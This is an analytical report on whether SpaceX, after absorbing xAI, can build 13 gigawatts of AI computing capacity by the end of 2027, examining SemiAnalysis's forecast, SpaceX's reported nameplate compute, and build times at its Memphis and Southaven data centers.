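# Can SpaceX build 13 gigawatts of AI compute by the end of 2027? The SemiAnalysis case

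## How did SpaceX become an AI cloud company, and what is a gigawatt of compute?

SpaceX is an American company that launches rockets and runs the Starlink satellite internet service. Since February 2026 it has also owned xAI, the artificial intelligence (AI) company that Elon Musk founded in 2023, along with its very large data centers in and around Memphis, Tennessee. SpaceX trains its Grok models there and rents a large part of the computing equipment to other AI developers, including Anthropic and Google. This makes it an AI cloud company, a business that charges others to use its AI chips over a network. In November 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis argued that SpaceX can have about 13 gigawatts of AI computing capacity by the end of 2027 and become the largest AI cloud in the world. A gigawatt (GW) is a unit of electric power equal to a billion watts, or 1,000 megawatts (MW). Companies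 measure computing capacity in gigawatts in several ways, which give quite different numbers.

### How the data centers came to SpaceX

xAI opened its first data center, Colossus (here Colossus 1), in 2024 in a converted factory in Memphis. It bought the land for a second complex, Colossus 2, in March 2025 and brought it online in January 2026, according to Moss, in *Musk*, a report of May 2026 for the trade publication Data Center Dynamics. Colossus 2 straddles a state line, with buildings in Memphis and in Southaven, Mississippi.

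SpaceX's acquisition of xAI took effect on 2 February 2026. The deal was mostly in stock and valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion, according to The Decoder's *SpaceX’s ambitious compute goals could require over two million Nvidia Rubin GPUs*. Because Musk controlled both companies, the accounting rules for companies under common control apply, and SpaceX now presents its past results as if it had always owned xAI. Any AI spending or computing capacity that SpaceX reports for 2025 is therefore xAI's from before the merger.

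SpaceX argued for the merger in its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the preliminary prospectus for its stock market listing, saying that its rockets and satellite factories would let it put data centers in orbit, where sunlight is nearly constant, starting as early as 2028. Those data centers would not count toward the 13 GW, which would all have to be on the ground by the end of 2027.

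SpaceX's shares began trading on the Nasdaq exchange in June 2026, after a record-breaking offering that valued the company at about $1.8 trillion. Outsiders had previously relied on Musk's remarks and satellite photographs to estimate the size of the Memphis sites. As a public company, SpaceX now reports a capacity figure and its spending every quarter. Much of that spending has shifted from rockets to AI. Bavto (2026), writing for the data center tracker Baxtel, calculated that AI's share of the combined companies' capital expenditure (money for long-lived assets such as buildings and chips) rose from 10% in 2023 to 86% in the second quarter of 2026.

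SpaceX rents out chips that xAI bought to train Grok, most obviously because Grok did not need them all. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Beyond rockets and satellites, SpaceX is quietly building an AI compute business*, describes the rentals as a use for spare capacity, and notes that Grok has lagged behind Anthropic's and OpenAI's models in both revenue and capability. The AI business lost about $6.4 billion on $3.2 billion of revenue in 2025. Meanwhile, other developers could not get enough computing power, and a large data center can take years to build. Sean Cray, an analyst at the credit rating agency Moody's, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that SpaceX can charge a premium to customers who need capacity immediately. The contracts with Anthropic and Google also let SpaceX reclaim the machines at 90 days' notice if Grok needs them.

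Renting out computing power quickly raised revenue. In the second quarter of 2026 the AI business took in $2.56 billion, and SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that $1.6 billion of that came from cloud agreements. Revenue reached $7.56 billion in the third quarter, though that includes Cursor, a coding tool SpaceX bought. SpaceX has since renamed the AI business its "Super Intelligence" segment, so both names appear in its reports. The company also no longer rents out only spare capacity. SpaceX wrote in the prospectus that it intends to keep offering computing power to outside customers, and its finance chief, Bret Johnsen, said in October that it was expanding supply both for them and for itself.

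### What SemiAnalysis is

SemiAnalysis is a research firm that covers AI chips and the data centers that house them. It publishes a newsletter, partly free and partly paid, and sells subscriptions to detailed models of the industry. Its Datacenter Industry Model tracks individual sites and estimates how much capacity each will have and when. Its Energy Model covers power supply, and its Capital, Compute and Markets model covers finance, including a projection of how SpaceX might fund its plans. Investors are among the subscribers.

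The 13 GW argument comes from *Elon Is Doing It Again*, an article by three SemiAnalysis analysts (Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2026) that draws on local government filings and dated pictures of construction sites. The analysts also use it to advertise the firm's Datacenter Industry Model, telling readers that its customers heard about a very large SpaceX order for 2027 on 23 June, six weeks before Musk spoke of it in public. Selling early sightings of new buildings seems to give the firm good reason to check sites carefully and get them right, but also to publish bold calls that attract subscribers.

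SpaceX, in turn, listed two SemiAnalysis publications on Nvidia hardware among the 41 outside sources for its prospectus, and said it had commissioned none of the 41.

### Why anyone counts computing in gigawatts

Counting chips is a poor way to measure an AI data center because the chips differ so much. GPUs do most AI computation, and the Colossus sites hold three kinds from Nvidia, the older H100 and the newer GB200 and GB300. The Decoder added up SpaceX's current and planned purchases of these and got about 540,000, but that total counts a GB300 the same as an H100, even though a GB300 does far more work and draws more power.

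Electric power is easier to compare. Manufacturers state how much power each system draws, and a site cannot run more chips than its power supply and cooling can support. Outsiders can also roughly estimate a site's power from photographs of its generators, substations and cooling units. For scale, Bavto put Northern Virginia, the largest data center market in the world, at about 9.9 GW in operation.

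A gigawatt measures electrical power, not computation. Newer chips do more computation with the same electricity, so a gigawatt installed in 2027 should be worth more to a customer than one installed in 2024. A forecast in gigawatts is about construction and equipment, and is only a rough guide to how much AI anyone can train or run.

### Four numbers for one site

The larger problem is that people say "gigawatts" and mean different things. Four measures matter for SpaceX.

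SpaceX reports *nameplate compute*, which it defined in its prospectus as "the number of GPUs installed in our data centers" at the end of a period, multiplied by "their respective all-in power draw". "All-in" presumably includes each GPU's share of the server around it, with its processors, memory and networking. The definition leaves out cooling, losses in the wiring, lighting and other overhead. SpaceX adds that the figure "does not represent actual power consumption or utilization", so a GPU that is installed but switched off counts in full.

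*Power reaching the computers* is the power a meter on the racks would measure. It falls below nameplate compute whenever some machines are off, idle or do not yet have electricity or cooling. Developers usually describe a building by the most power it can deliver to its computers, which they call critical IT load.

*Total site power* adds everything else the site consumes, especially cooling. The standard measure of this overhead is power usage effectiveness, the ratio of total site power to the power that goes to the computers. A ratio of 1.25 means the site needs another 25 MW for every 100 MW of computing.

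*Power-and-cooling capacity* is the electricity supply and cooling a site has ready, whether or not it has chips to use them. Musk told analysts in August that SpaceX's goal was to have "far more power cooling and electrical equipment than we have GPUs", because GPUs cost so much more than the equipment around them that they are the last thing to leave idle.

Suppose a site has 100,000 GPUs with an all-in draw of 2 kilowatts (kW) each. The operator has switched on 75,000 of them, and they run at an average of 80% of their full draw. Cooling and losses add a quarter to the chips' draw. The operator has also installed generators and cooling for 300 MW because more chips are on the way.

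| Measure | How it comes about | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nameplate compute | 100,000 GPUs × 2 kW | 200 MW |
| Power reaching the computers | 75,000 GPUs × 2 kW × 80% | 120 MW |
| Total site power | 120 MW × 1.25 | 150 MW |
| Power-and-cooling capacity | Equipment in place | 300 MW |

An owner could truthfully quote any of the four, and the largest is two and a half times the smallest. Nameplate compute counts idle chips, so it overstates what is running today. The site will also need more electricity than the nameplate figure suggests, because running every GPU at full draw would require 250 MW of site power for the 200 MW of nameplate compute.

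Something like this happened at Colossus 2. Musk said that the site offered 1 GW when it came online in January 2026, but Moss noted that satellite images from the same month reportedly showed cooling equipment for only about 350 MW. At the end of March, SpaceX reported 1.0 GW of nameplate compute for all its data centers together. If Colossus 1 accounts for roughly 300 MW of that, as Moss estimates, Colossus 2 had only about 700 MW of installed chips two months after Musk's claim. Perhaps Musk was counting both sites, or chips still to come, and SpaceX may well have added cooling equipment between January and March. Still, anyone who took 1 GW in January to mean working computers would probably have overestimated the site's capacity by a factor of nearly three.

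The caveat also tends to be left out when the figure is repeated. Elsewhere in the prospectus, SpaceX wrote that the two Colossus sites "collectively provide approximately 1.0 gigawatt of compute power", without mentioning idle chips, and Quiroz-Gutierrez gave the figure in much the same form.

The same confusion can affect forecasts. On the August earnings call, Musk forecast compute closer to 10 GW than to 5 at the end of 2027, and power-and-cooling capacity of perhaps 15 GW, against a tentative target of 20. Bavto pointed out that the 15 GW refers to the output of power plants and that SpaceX offered no way to convert one figure into the other. Bavto also complained that nobody on the call defined nameplate compute, although SpaceX's listing documents had included a definition since May.

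### What SpaceX has reported so far

Few figures are available for SpaceX's nameplate compute capacity. SpaceX's prospectus charts 300 MW for March 2025, and its quarterly results supply most of the rest. The latest figure, 1.7 GW, appears in EconoTimes' *SpaceX Reports 1.7 Gigawatts of Compute Capacity as Sites Expand* (2026).

| Date | Nameplate compute | Reported by |
| --- | --- | --- |
| March 2025 | 0.3 GW | Moss |
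| June 2025 | 0.4 GW | SiliconANGLE |
| March 2026 | 1.0 GW | SpaceX |
| June 2026 | 1.4 GW | SiliconANGLE |
| September 2026 | 1.7 GW | EconoTimes |

SpaceX's capacity more than quadrupled between June 2025 and September 2026, which is very fast by industry standards. The company added 1.3 GW over those fifteen months. If the 13 GW in the forecast means nameplate compute, SpaceX would have to add 11.3 GW, nearly nine times as much, in the fifteen months from the end of September 2026 to the end of 2027. Growth had not yet sped up in the most recent quarter, when the company added 0.3 GW, slightly less than the 0.4 GW it added the quarter before.

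Management expects the pace to pick up soon. In August it told investors to expect more than 2 GW by the end of 2026. In October Johnsen raised the forecast to nearly 2 GW by the end of that month and 2.5 to 3 GW by the end of the year, EconoTimes reported. SpaceX would have to add 0.8 to 1.3 GW in a single quarter, roughly three to four times what it added in the summer. In its third-quarter report, *Form 10-Q* (2026), SpaceX classes its planned expansion of nameplate compute as a forward-looking statement, warns that it might not achieve it, and lists power, GPUs and other critical components among the things it must first obtain. The year-end figure will be the first hard test of whether SpaceX can build at close to the speed 13 GW requires.

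## What exactly does SemiAnalysis claim, and where does the figure of 13 GW come from?

The figure of 13 GW comes from Musk, who gave it on SpaceX's earnings call of 20 October 2026. Two weeks later, SemiAnalysis published an article assessing whether the target was feasible. The analysts' own estimate is lower. By early November they had identified more than 9 GW of capacity, and they thought it possible that SpaceX would reach the rest in time. They had made much the same argument in August, when Musk was talking about roughly 10 GW.

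### The August argument for 10 GW

Musk made his forecast of closer to 10 GW than 5 on 4 August, on SpaceX's first earnings call as a public company. In the edited transcript (SpaceX, 2026), Adam Jonas of Morgan Stanley asks him whether he means nameplate compute, and how sure he is of the permits, chips and turbines. Musk did not dispute the term, so the target most naturally refers to installed GPUs. He answered the rest of the question mainly by citing a larger target of 20 GW of power and cooling. He said he really expected 15 GW, the amount left if a quarter of the projects ran late. He added that SpaceX had an understanding with Nvidia for a large share of Nvidia's 2027 output, but he did not mention permits. Fortune (2026) presented the 20 GW as Musk's response to an analyst's questioning, and as going further than the company's guidance of just over 2 GW for the end of 2026.

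Three days later, Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Nanos (2026) said in *SpaceX 10GW in 2027* that the number was real. They thought SpaceX was on track for about 10 GW by the end of 2027, and their evidence was mostly the speed of construction so far. xAI had built its first 300 MW in Memphis in 122 days. A new building at Colossus 2, nicknamed MiniHard, was on course to reach 450 to 500 MW about five months after its walls started going up. The gas plant in Southaven had grown from 27 turbines to 69 between February and July.

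The analysts conceded that 10 GW in one year would be "a different story", and that SpaceX would have to search the whole country for land with easy permits and access to gas. They thought there were more than enough such places, and gave subscribers a list of suitable ones, along with a paywalled discussion of sites they suspected Musk might take. This is fairly weak evidence, because the list makes it plausible that SpaceX could find somewhere to build but doesn't show that SpaceX has bought, or even looked at, any of the sites.

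They also used the 10 GW figure inconsistently. In one place it is the total at the end of 2027, and in another it is the amount SpaceX might build "in just a single year". The two differ by the roughly 2 GW that SpaceX would already have when 2027 began. They attributed to Musk a "conservative" aim of adding 6 to 8 GW that year, but neither the word nor the range appears in SpaceX's transcript. He may have said it elsewhere, or they may have taken a total of 8 to 10 GW and subtracted the 2 GW expected at the end of 2026.

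Knuhtsen and colleagues open the November article by saying that many readers called the forecast impossible, and they reply by pointing to the construction since then.

### How 10 GW became 13 GW

Musk raised the target on the October call, eleven weeks after the August one. *SpaceX, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a newsletter that has been comparing SpaceX's announced plans with its cash since May, quotes his remarks based on three published transcripts. He said he was "highly confident of 10 gigawatts incremental" in 2027 and would be "surprised if we brought on less than 13 gigawatts of compute" by the end of that year.

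The passage around the second remark shows that 13 GW is the total for the end of 2027, including everything SpaceX had already installed, rather than new capacity. In the Chinese-language transcript in 金融界's *SpaceX(SPCX.US)Q3电话会* (2026), Musk describes the 10 GW as coming on top of the roughly 3 GW he expects at the end of 2026. He then says the 3 GW may be anywhere from 2.5 to 3, and restates the sum "in other words" as 13 GW. That is the top of his own range, since 2.5 plus 10 is 12.5.

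| | 4 August | 20 October |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compute at the end of 2026 | Over 2 GW | 2.5 to 3 GW |
| Compute added in 2027 | No figure in the transcript | 10 GW |
| Compute at the end of 2027 | Closer to 10 GW than 5 | At least 13 GW |
| Power and cooling | Target of 20 GW in place by the end of 2027, about 15 GW expected | Plan for 20 GW of new capacity in 2027 |

The power target also changed, although the figure stayed at 20 GW. In August, that was the total SpaceX hoped to have in place. In October, it was the amount SpaceX planned to add in 2027 alone. According to Cape Fear Advisors, Musk called this difficult but not impossible, and also saw a small but "non-zero possibility" of more than 20 GW of compute.

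Musk was probably confident because the company had found more places to build. Growth in installed chips does not explain his confidence, because it was slower in the third quarter than in the second. SemiAnalysis told its subscribers on 14 September that it had spotted more than 2 GW of new sites at Colossus 2 and at Starbase, SpaceX's rocket campus in southern Texas. Musk also said in October that he had been spending about four days a week in Memphis getting Colossus 2 running, so he presumably knew a good deal about construction there that was not yet reflected in quarterly figures.

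The November article doesn't make clear whether 13 GW is SpaceX's total capacity or the amount it will add. Knuhtsen and colleagues write that SpaceX has revised its estimate to about 13 GW "in 2027", and their subtitle includes the phrase "13GW in 1.5 Years". A reader could easily take either phrase to mean 13 GW of new capacity. Building that much in 2027 would be 30% more than Musk forecast for the year and would bring the total to about 16 GW. The subtitle is closer to the truth, because SpaceX had 1.4 GW at the start of the year and a half and would need to build 11.6 GW to reach 13 GW.

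The trade press sorted out part of this. Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX plans to build more data center compute than Google's entire lifetime* correctly treats the 10 GW as an addition, but adds it to an "existing 3 GW". SpaceX had 1.7 GW at the end of September, and 3 GW was Musk's hope for the end of the year. (The same report calls the research firm "Semiaccurate", which may puzzle anyone looking for the original.)

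### The November argument, step by step

Knuhtsen and colleagues published *Elon Is Doing It Again* on 3 November.

1. SpaceX has raised its target to about 13 GW. No company has ever built so much in so short a time, and the analysts put it at about as much as Google has built in its whole history.
2. SpaceX may now be the fastest data center builder in the world. Colossus 2 is adding nearly 2 GW in just under a year. The analysts put construction of MiniHard at about five months, and expect a building on a newly bought plot across the Mississippi line to take about four.
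3. Work has already begun on 3.6 GW, some of it at existing sites and some at new ones.
4. Further sites bring the capacity that the analysts have identified to more than 9 GW. SemiAnalysis sends its notes on the individual sites to paying subscribers.
5. Musk has more than 8 GW of power under his management, and SpaceX often finds the power for a site while construction is under way. The detailed discussion of how it is likely to do so is behind the paywall.
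6. SpaceX is turning rocket campuses into data center sites, and TeraFab, Musk's planned chip factory in Texas, will probably have a data center too. An analysis of one more possible site is behind the paywall.
7. Renting out the machines pays very well. The analysts call SpaceX the most profitable neocloud on earth, but their estimate of what it could charge in future contracts, which draws on their model of SpaceX's funding, is behind the paywall.

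SemiAnalysis concludes that 13 GW is possible. The title goes further, saying that SpaceX *will* be the world's biggest AI cloud. In August the analysts described SpaceX as "on track" for 10 GW, so they have become a little more cautious about the exact number as the target has risen. They give no probability in either article's main statement of the claim, and "possible" could mean anything from very unlikely to a 50% chance. The press picked up the claim about speed first. Hsiao (2026) reported it on 4 November in *SpaceX is reportedly building AI data centers faster than anyone*, keeping the analysts' "may" in the text but dropping it from the headline.

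The biggest omission is chips. The topics the analysts advertise, in both the free and paid sections, are sites, batteries, turbines, housing for construction workers and contract prices. Musk's target is for installed GPUs, so a building with power but no GPUs doesn't count towards it. Leaving out chips would be reasonable if only power and buildings held SpaceX back, and Musk did say in October that these constrain AI more than chips do.

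### What the four figures count

The argument depends on four figures, which differ both in who produced them and in what they measure.

| Figure | Where it comes from | What it supports |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 13 GW targeted | Musk, on the October call | SpaceX intends to have this much compute in total by the end of 2027 |
| More than 9 GW identified | SemiAnalysis's Datacenter Industry Model | The analysts can point to places where they expect this much capacity |
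| More than 8 GW of power | SemiAnalysis's Energy Model | Musk has, or is arranging, this much electricity supply |
| 3.6 GW under construction | SemiAnalysis's observation of sites | Builders have started work on this much |

The strongest of these is the 3.6 GW under construction, because building on that scale is hard to fake and expensive to abandon. If none of it overlaps with the 1.7 GW of chips that SpaceX had installed by the end of September, finishing it all and filling it with GPUs would bring SpaceX to 5.3 GW. The other 7.7 GW needed to reach 13 GW would have to come from buildings not yet started in early November, or from finished ones still waiting for chips.

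How far the 9 GW falls short of the target depends on what it includes, which SemiAnalysis doesn't make clear. It describes the 9 GW both as capacity it has "identified" and as data center power "coming online". If the figure covers everything SpaceX will have at the end of 2027, including the chips already running, the shortfall is up to 4 GW. If it comes on top of the 1.7 GW from September, SpaceX would reach at least 10.7 GW, leaving a shortfall of at most 2.3 GW. On the most generous reading, it comes on top of the 3 GW that Musk expects at the end of 2026, and the shortfall is only about 1 GW. Some of the sites are also less certain than others. Cranes are already at work at some, but the article also discusses a site that "may" house a data center. Musk assumed in August that a quarter of SpaceX's power projects would run late, and the same discount would reduce 9 GW to less than 7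 GW.

Musk expected about 15 GW of power and cooling by the end of 2027, even after delays. SemiAnalysis has a commercial incentive to find as much as it can, but it had found only 8 GW of power, a little over half of Musk's figure and less than the data center capacity. The analysts take this as a sign that SpaceX is building so quickly that the power supply comes later, and they may be right. The 8 GW "under Elon's management" may also leave out electricity that SpaceX will buy from utilities. Still, on the evidence in the article, SpaceX does not yet have the surplus of power that Musk's plan relies on.

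Musk and SemiAnalysis also measure different things. Musk's 13 GW counts installed GPUs, while SemiAnalysis mostly tracks buildings and their power. In its September 2025 article on Colossus 2, SemiAnalysis warned on its chart of data center capacity that GPUs become operational some time after the data center does. If the same holds in 2027, SpaceX could complete 13 GW of buildings in December and still report much less nameplate compute for the year. SemiAnalysis could then fairly claim to have been right about construction even though Musk missed his target.

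### How fast SpaceX would have to build

To grow from 1.4 GW at the end of June 2026 to 13 GW at the end of 2027, SpaceX would have to add 11.6 GW in 18 months, or an average of 0.64 GW a month. Under Musk's schedule, most of that would come in 2027, when SpaceX would have to add 0.83 GW a month.

| Period | Compute added | Average per month |
| --- | --- | --- |
| April to June 2026 (reported) | 0.4 GW | 0.13 GW |
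| July to September 2026 (reported) | 0.3 GW | 0.10 GW |
| October to December 2026 (forecast) | 0.8 to 1.3 GW | 0.27 to 0.43 GW |
| All of 2027 (target) | 10 GW | 0.83 GW |

The pace for 2027 is more than six times the pace in the second quarter of 2026. If SpaceX had kept adding 0.4 GW a quarter, it would have 3.8 GW at the end of 2027. If it hits its forecast for the last quarter of 2026 and then holds that pace for a year, it will have between 5.7 and 8.2 GW. That would be a very large amount for one company to build, but even the upper end, which would roughly bear out what Musk said in August, is well short of 13 GW.

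A linear projection may be too low for a company growing this quickly. SpaceX's nameplate compute grew 3.5-fold in the year to June 2026, and another 18 months at that rate would bring it to about 9.2 GW. But the result is very sensitive to the starting point. Cape Fear Advisors gives 0.6 GW for September 2025, so compute grew only 2.8-fold in the year to September 2026, and continuing at that rate gives about 6.2 GW at the end of 2027. Because a single slow quarter lowers the projection by 3 GW, neither version deserves much weight.

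In October, Musk also described the pace in chips. He expected SpaceX to bring about 200,000 GB300 processors online in each remaining month of 2026 and to continue at that rate in 2027, mostly with the newer Vera Rubin systems. Cape Fear Advisors estimates that a GB300 draws 1.4 to 2.0 kW all-in, so 200,000 of them would draw between 0.28 and 0.40 GW. That pace is consistent with the forecast for the end of 2026 but much harder to reconcile with the one for 2027. Twelve months at that rate would add 2.4 million processors, and each would have to draw about 4.2 kW, at least twice as much as a GB300, for the total to reach 10 GW. SpaceX would probably need some combination of processors that draw far more power than a GB300 and a much faster monthly pace than Musk's remark suggests.

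The construction figures support SemiAnalysis's case better. If a company always has 3.6 GW of buildings in progress and each takes four to five months, it completes between 0.72 and 0.9 GW a month, which is almost exactly the rate Musk's 2027 target requires. So SpaceX could keep building at the speed the analysts say it already does, as long as it started a new building of the same size every time it finished one, throughout the year.

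The weak point in this calculation is the build time. The analysts give four to five months for single buildings at Colossus 2, where SpaceX already had workers and a power plant nearby. For MiniHard, they count from the start of vertical construction, after the ground was ready. A whole project also includes buying land, obtaining permits, bringing in power and installing the GPUs. If the whole project took nine months on average, the same 3.6 GW of work in progress would yield only 0.4 GW a month, and SpaceX would need twice as much under way to keep the same pace.

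### What an outsider can check

SemiAnalysis publishes more of its evidence than most forecasters do, but not the parts that produce its totals. The easiest evidence to verify is the article's images, which include a sequence showing Colossus 2 and a view of Starbase dated 29 October 2026. Anyone who buys satellite photographs could confirm that buildings have gone up. Estimating megawatts from a building is harder because it requires assumptions about the equipment inside, and two careful analysts could reach quite different figures.

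Local filings are better still, because they are public and officials have to act on them. The article supports its TeraFab claim with a clip of SpaceX's representatives speaking to officials in Grimes County, Texas. Some outside support for the Starbase claim came on 11 November, when Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk wants to build a $24 billion gas-powered AI supercomputer* reported that a data center there was due to go up for approval in December. This confirms that SpaceX wants to build at Starbase, but also that the project still needed official approval after the analysts had counted new capacity there.

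Nobody outside the firm can check the supply-chain reports. The main one is from June, when SemiAnalysis told subscribers that an order for an additional 5 to 10 GW in 2027 was "floating around the supply chain". Musk's remarks in August fell within that range, so the firm's sources clearly knew something. But suppliers would have heard about the order from SpaceX, so the rumor and Musk's targets may well come from the same internal plan. In that case, the match confirms that SpaceX had the plan but is no evidence that it can carry it out.

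The 9 GW and 8 GW figures come from proprietary models. Checking them would require the list of sites, the capacity assigned to each and the date the analysts expect each to open. Subscribers can see at least some of this. Everyone else has to rely on the firm's reputation or wait for SpaceX's quarterly count of nameplate compute. That count should eventually show whether the figures were right, but the one for June 2027 will probably not appear until around August. By then, a building that takes five months to construct would already have to be under way to count toward the end-of-2027 target.

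## How fast has SpaceX built around Memphis, and can that pace be repeated?

The building record around Memphis is the strongest part of the case for 13 GW. xAI, and then SpaceX, brought several large blocks of computing into use there, each in well under a year, and the blocks grew from about 130 MW to nearly 500 MW. However, the build times people quote make the work look somewhat faster than it was, because they are measured from different starting points to different end points.

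Builders first finish a data center's walls and roof, then add power and cooling. Technicians install and connect the chips, and eventually the operator runs everything at full load. SpaceX's nameplate compute goes up when the chips are installed. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks large data centers through satellite images and permits, normally allows 150 days between a finished roof and first operation. SemiAnalysis gives the same five months for the entire MiniHard build.

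### From Colossus 1 to MiniHard

xAI built Colossus 1 in a former Electrolux factory. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues credit it with building 300 MW there in 122 days, which seems too generous. Heffernan (2026), in *SpaceX*, an article for an investor site, cites the company's own account, in which xAI built the site in 122 days and took another 92 to double it to 200,000 GPUs. The first 122 days therefore produced about 100,000 GPUs. Colossus 1 now holds 230,000 and draws a little over 300 MW, or about 1.3 kW per GPU, so the first 100,000 would have drawn around 130 MW. That was still very quick, but it is less than half of what SemiAnalysis credits to those four months.

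The first phase of Colossus 2 also went into an existing building, a warehouse of a million square feet that xAI bought on 7 March 2025. *xAI's Colossus 2* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou, 2025) counts 119 chillers outside by 22 August, enough to cool roughly 200 MW, and says xAI went from zero to 200 MW in the six months after the purchase. That figure is for cooling capacity, and the build log on Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) page shows that the gas turbines across the state line were still not fully connected on 8 September. Epoch AI thinks the first cluster, of about 110,000 GB200s, was running by 19 October, seven and a half months after the purchase. Moss gave January 2026 as the date the site came online, so even the opening of a finished cluster is hard to date from outside.

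MiniHard was the first building SpaceX put up from bare ground. SemiAnalysis forecast that it would take five months from the start of vertical construction in March 2026, and in November Knuhtsen and colleagues treated that forecast as met. When Musk announced the building in July, he gave its capacity as 220,000 GB300s.

The chips seem to have followed quickly, judging by SpaceX's own figures. In August, Epoch AI expected Colossus 2 to reach 1,531 MW only in late February 2027, after a third building was completed. Epoch AI doesn't name that building, but the roof was half finished in mid-June, which fits MiniHard. The 1,531 MW covers more than the GPU servers and, by Epoch AI's own ratio, corresponds to about 1.3 GW of nameplate compute. SpaceX reported 1.7 GW at the end of September, or 1.4 GW without the 0.3 GW at Colossus 1. It had therefore apparently installed the chips about five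 months before Epoch AI expected the site to be able to run them.

Some of those chips were probably not running yet. On 25 September Musk listed the machines at both sites. At roughly 2 kW for each GB300, his list comes to about 1.4 GW, compared with the 1.7 GW that SpaceX reported for 30 September. Musk added, according to Heffernan, that another 220,000 GB300s would be "fully operational next week". If that batch was MiniHard, the building took six to seven months from the start of vertical construction to full operation. SemiAnalysis's five months would then be roughly right for construction, but a customer would have waited a month or two longer for full operation.

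SemiAnalysis may also have chosen SpaceX's faster builds as examples. SpaceX has another data center project in Southaven, the $20 billion Macrohardrr. The free text of SemiAnalysis's two 2026 articles doesn't give a build time for it. State inspectors thought work there had begun around the start of 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *SpaceXAI Started Southaven Data Center Construction Without Water Permits, Mississippi Alleges* (2026). A news photograph from 2 August shows builders still at work on a SpaceX data center in Southaven, presumably this one, which would mean construction had already lasted about seven months.

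### Gun Range and Spam

Gun Range is almost certainly the former police and fire training ground that Strebig (2026) described in *SpaceXAI and Southaven agree to $40M land swap* for the Memphis *Commercial Appeal*. The site covers 51 acres in Southaven, directly across from SpaceX's power plant. The city traded it for 69 acres elsewhere and $40 million for new city facilities, and on 1 September the aldermen approved the design of a "data storage" building of roughly 660,000 square feet. Neither SpaceX nor SemiAnalysis has publicly stated the site's capacity. In 2025 SemiAnalysis thought that two million square feet at Colossus 2 could hold more than 1 GW, and at that density Gun Range would hold at least 330 MW.

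Knuhtsen and colleagues expect Gun Range to take about four months, but they don't say when the four months began. Inspectors found work already under way at the training ground on 16 July. But SemiAnalysis says no data hall had started to rise above the ground at its newly identified sites, presumably including Gun Range, when it wrote to subscribers on 14 September. The four months would end in mid-November if counted from mid-July, or in mid-January 2027 if counted from mid-September, which is closer to the way the analysts timed MiniHard.

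Spam takes its name from the meat-processing plant it will replace. *Two more SpaceXAI data centers planned for Southaven* (Harress, 2026) reports that SpaceX, eight city officials and the state environmental regulator did not answer questions about Spam. Musk then named it publicly around the end of October, when he wrote that Gun Range was on course to be operational by the end of November and Spam in December.

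| Project | Built on | Clock starts | Clock stops | Time | Capacity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Colossus 1, first half | Former factory | Start of work | About 100,000 GPUs in place | 122 days | About 130 MW |
| Colossus 1, both halves | Former factory | Start of work | 200,000 GPUs in place | 214 days | About 260 MW |
| Colossus 2, first phase | Warehouse | Purchase, 7 March 2025 | Cooling in place, 22 August 2025 | 5.5 months | About 200 MW |
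| Colossus 2, first phase | Warehouse | Purchase, 7 March 2025 | Chips running by 19 October 2025 | 7.5 months | About 210 MW |
| MiniHard | Bare ground | Vertical construction, March 2026 | Construction finished | About 5 months | 450 to 500 MW |
| Gun Range | Police training ground | Unclear | Forecast for end of November 2026 | About 4 months (forecast) | Perhaps 330 MW or more |
| Spam | Meat plant site | Unknown | Forecast for December 2026 | Unknown | Unknown |

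As of 5 December there seems to be no public confirmation that Gun Range opened on time. On 29 November, the day before Gun Range's deadline, Musk posted that Colossus 2 "is being connected" to the regional grid for almost 1 GW more power, according to Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 2* (2026). That link was therefore unfinished, but this doesn't show that Gun Range is late, because the building could run on gas from the plant across the road. Spam still has most of December to open. An announcement that either building is "operational" could mean that a few racks are running or that the whole building is.

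### Why the builds go so quickly

Reusing a building saves the time needed to lay foundations and put up walls and a roof. This explains much of the speed at Colossus 1 and the start of Colossus 2, but none of the speed at MiniHard. MiniHard matters most for the forecast because SpaceX would struggle to find twenty empty factories of the right size beside good gas pipelines, but it can put up a new shell almost anywhere it can get land and permission.

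SpaceX also overlaps construction steps that other builders might do one after another. At Colossus 2, some racks were in place in July 2025, before all the chillers had arrived and months before the turbines were connected. The company then expanded the site in stages, so each part can start earning money while the rest is still under construction. According to Epoch AI, in April 2026 one large array of cooling fans was working, a second was half built, and workers were just starting a third for the next building.

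Starting to build before the power supply is settled also saves time, if the power arrives by the time it is needed. At Colossus 2 in 2025, power was probably the last thing to be ready, since the cooling was ready in August and the turbines only in September or October. Starting early can move the delay from the start of a project to the end, when expensive chips are already in the building.

Building near the state line has also helped. When people in Memphis objected to turbines, xAI put its power plant about a kilometer away in Mississippi, where regulators let it start without a full permit. SpaceX now has data halls or building plots on both sides of the line, all close enough to share crews and some power equipment. Southaven's government has been welcoming too. Its planning commission approved the Gun Range plans unanimously, and only one alderman, Charlie Hoots, voted against the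 design. Building elsewhere may be harder. Harress notes that voters across the country rejected data center projects in the November elections.

SpaceX sometimes starts building before it has the permits. Broadband Breakfast reported that the July inspections found construction at both Gun Range and Macrohardrr without the permits that limit muddy runoff. SpaceX told investors that the penalties could reach $6.1 million. Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month to rent Colossus 1, by Heffernan's figures, so SpaceX takes in $6.1 million from that site in under four hours. A fine that size won't slow SpaceX down, though a court order to stop work might.

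### How many MiniHards make 10 GW?

Musk plans to add 10 GW in 2027. That is 20 to 22 buildings the size of MiniHard (450 to 500 MW each), or nearly two a month. If each takes five months to build, SpaceX needs to have eight or nine under construction throughout the year.

| Months from start to running chips | Buildings under way at once | Capacity under way at once | Latest start that counts for 2027 |
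| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | About 7 | 3.3 GW | End of August 2027 |
| 5 | 8 to 9 | 4.2 GW | End of July 2027 |
| 7.5 | 13 to 14 | 6.3 GW | Mid-May 2027 |
| 12 | 20 to 22 | 10 GW | Start of January 2027 |

SemiAnalysis reports 3.6 GW under construction, equal to seven or eight MiniHards. That is close to the number SpaceX would need under construction if each took five months to build. But some of this capacity should open before the end of 2026 and count toward this year's total instead of next year's, so SpaceX would have to replace it immediately with new starts.

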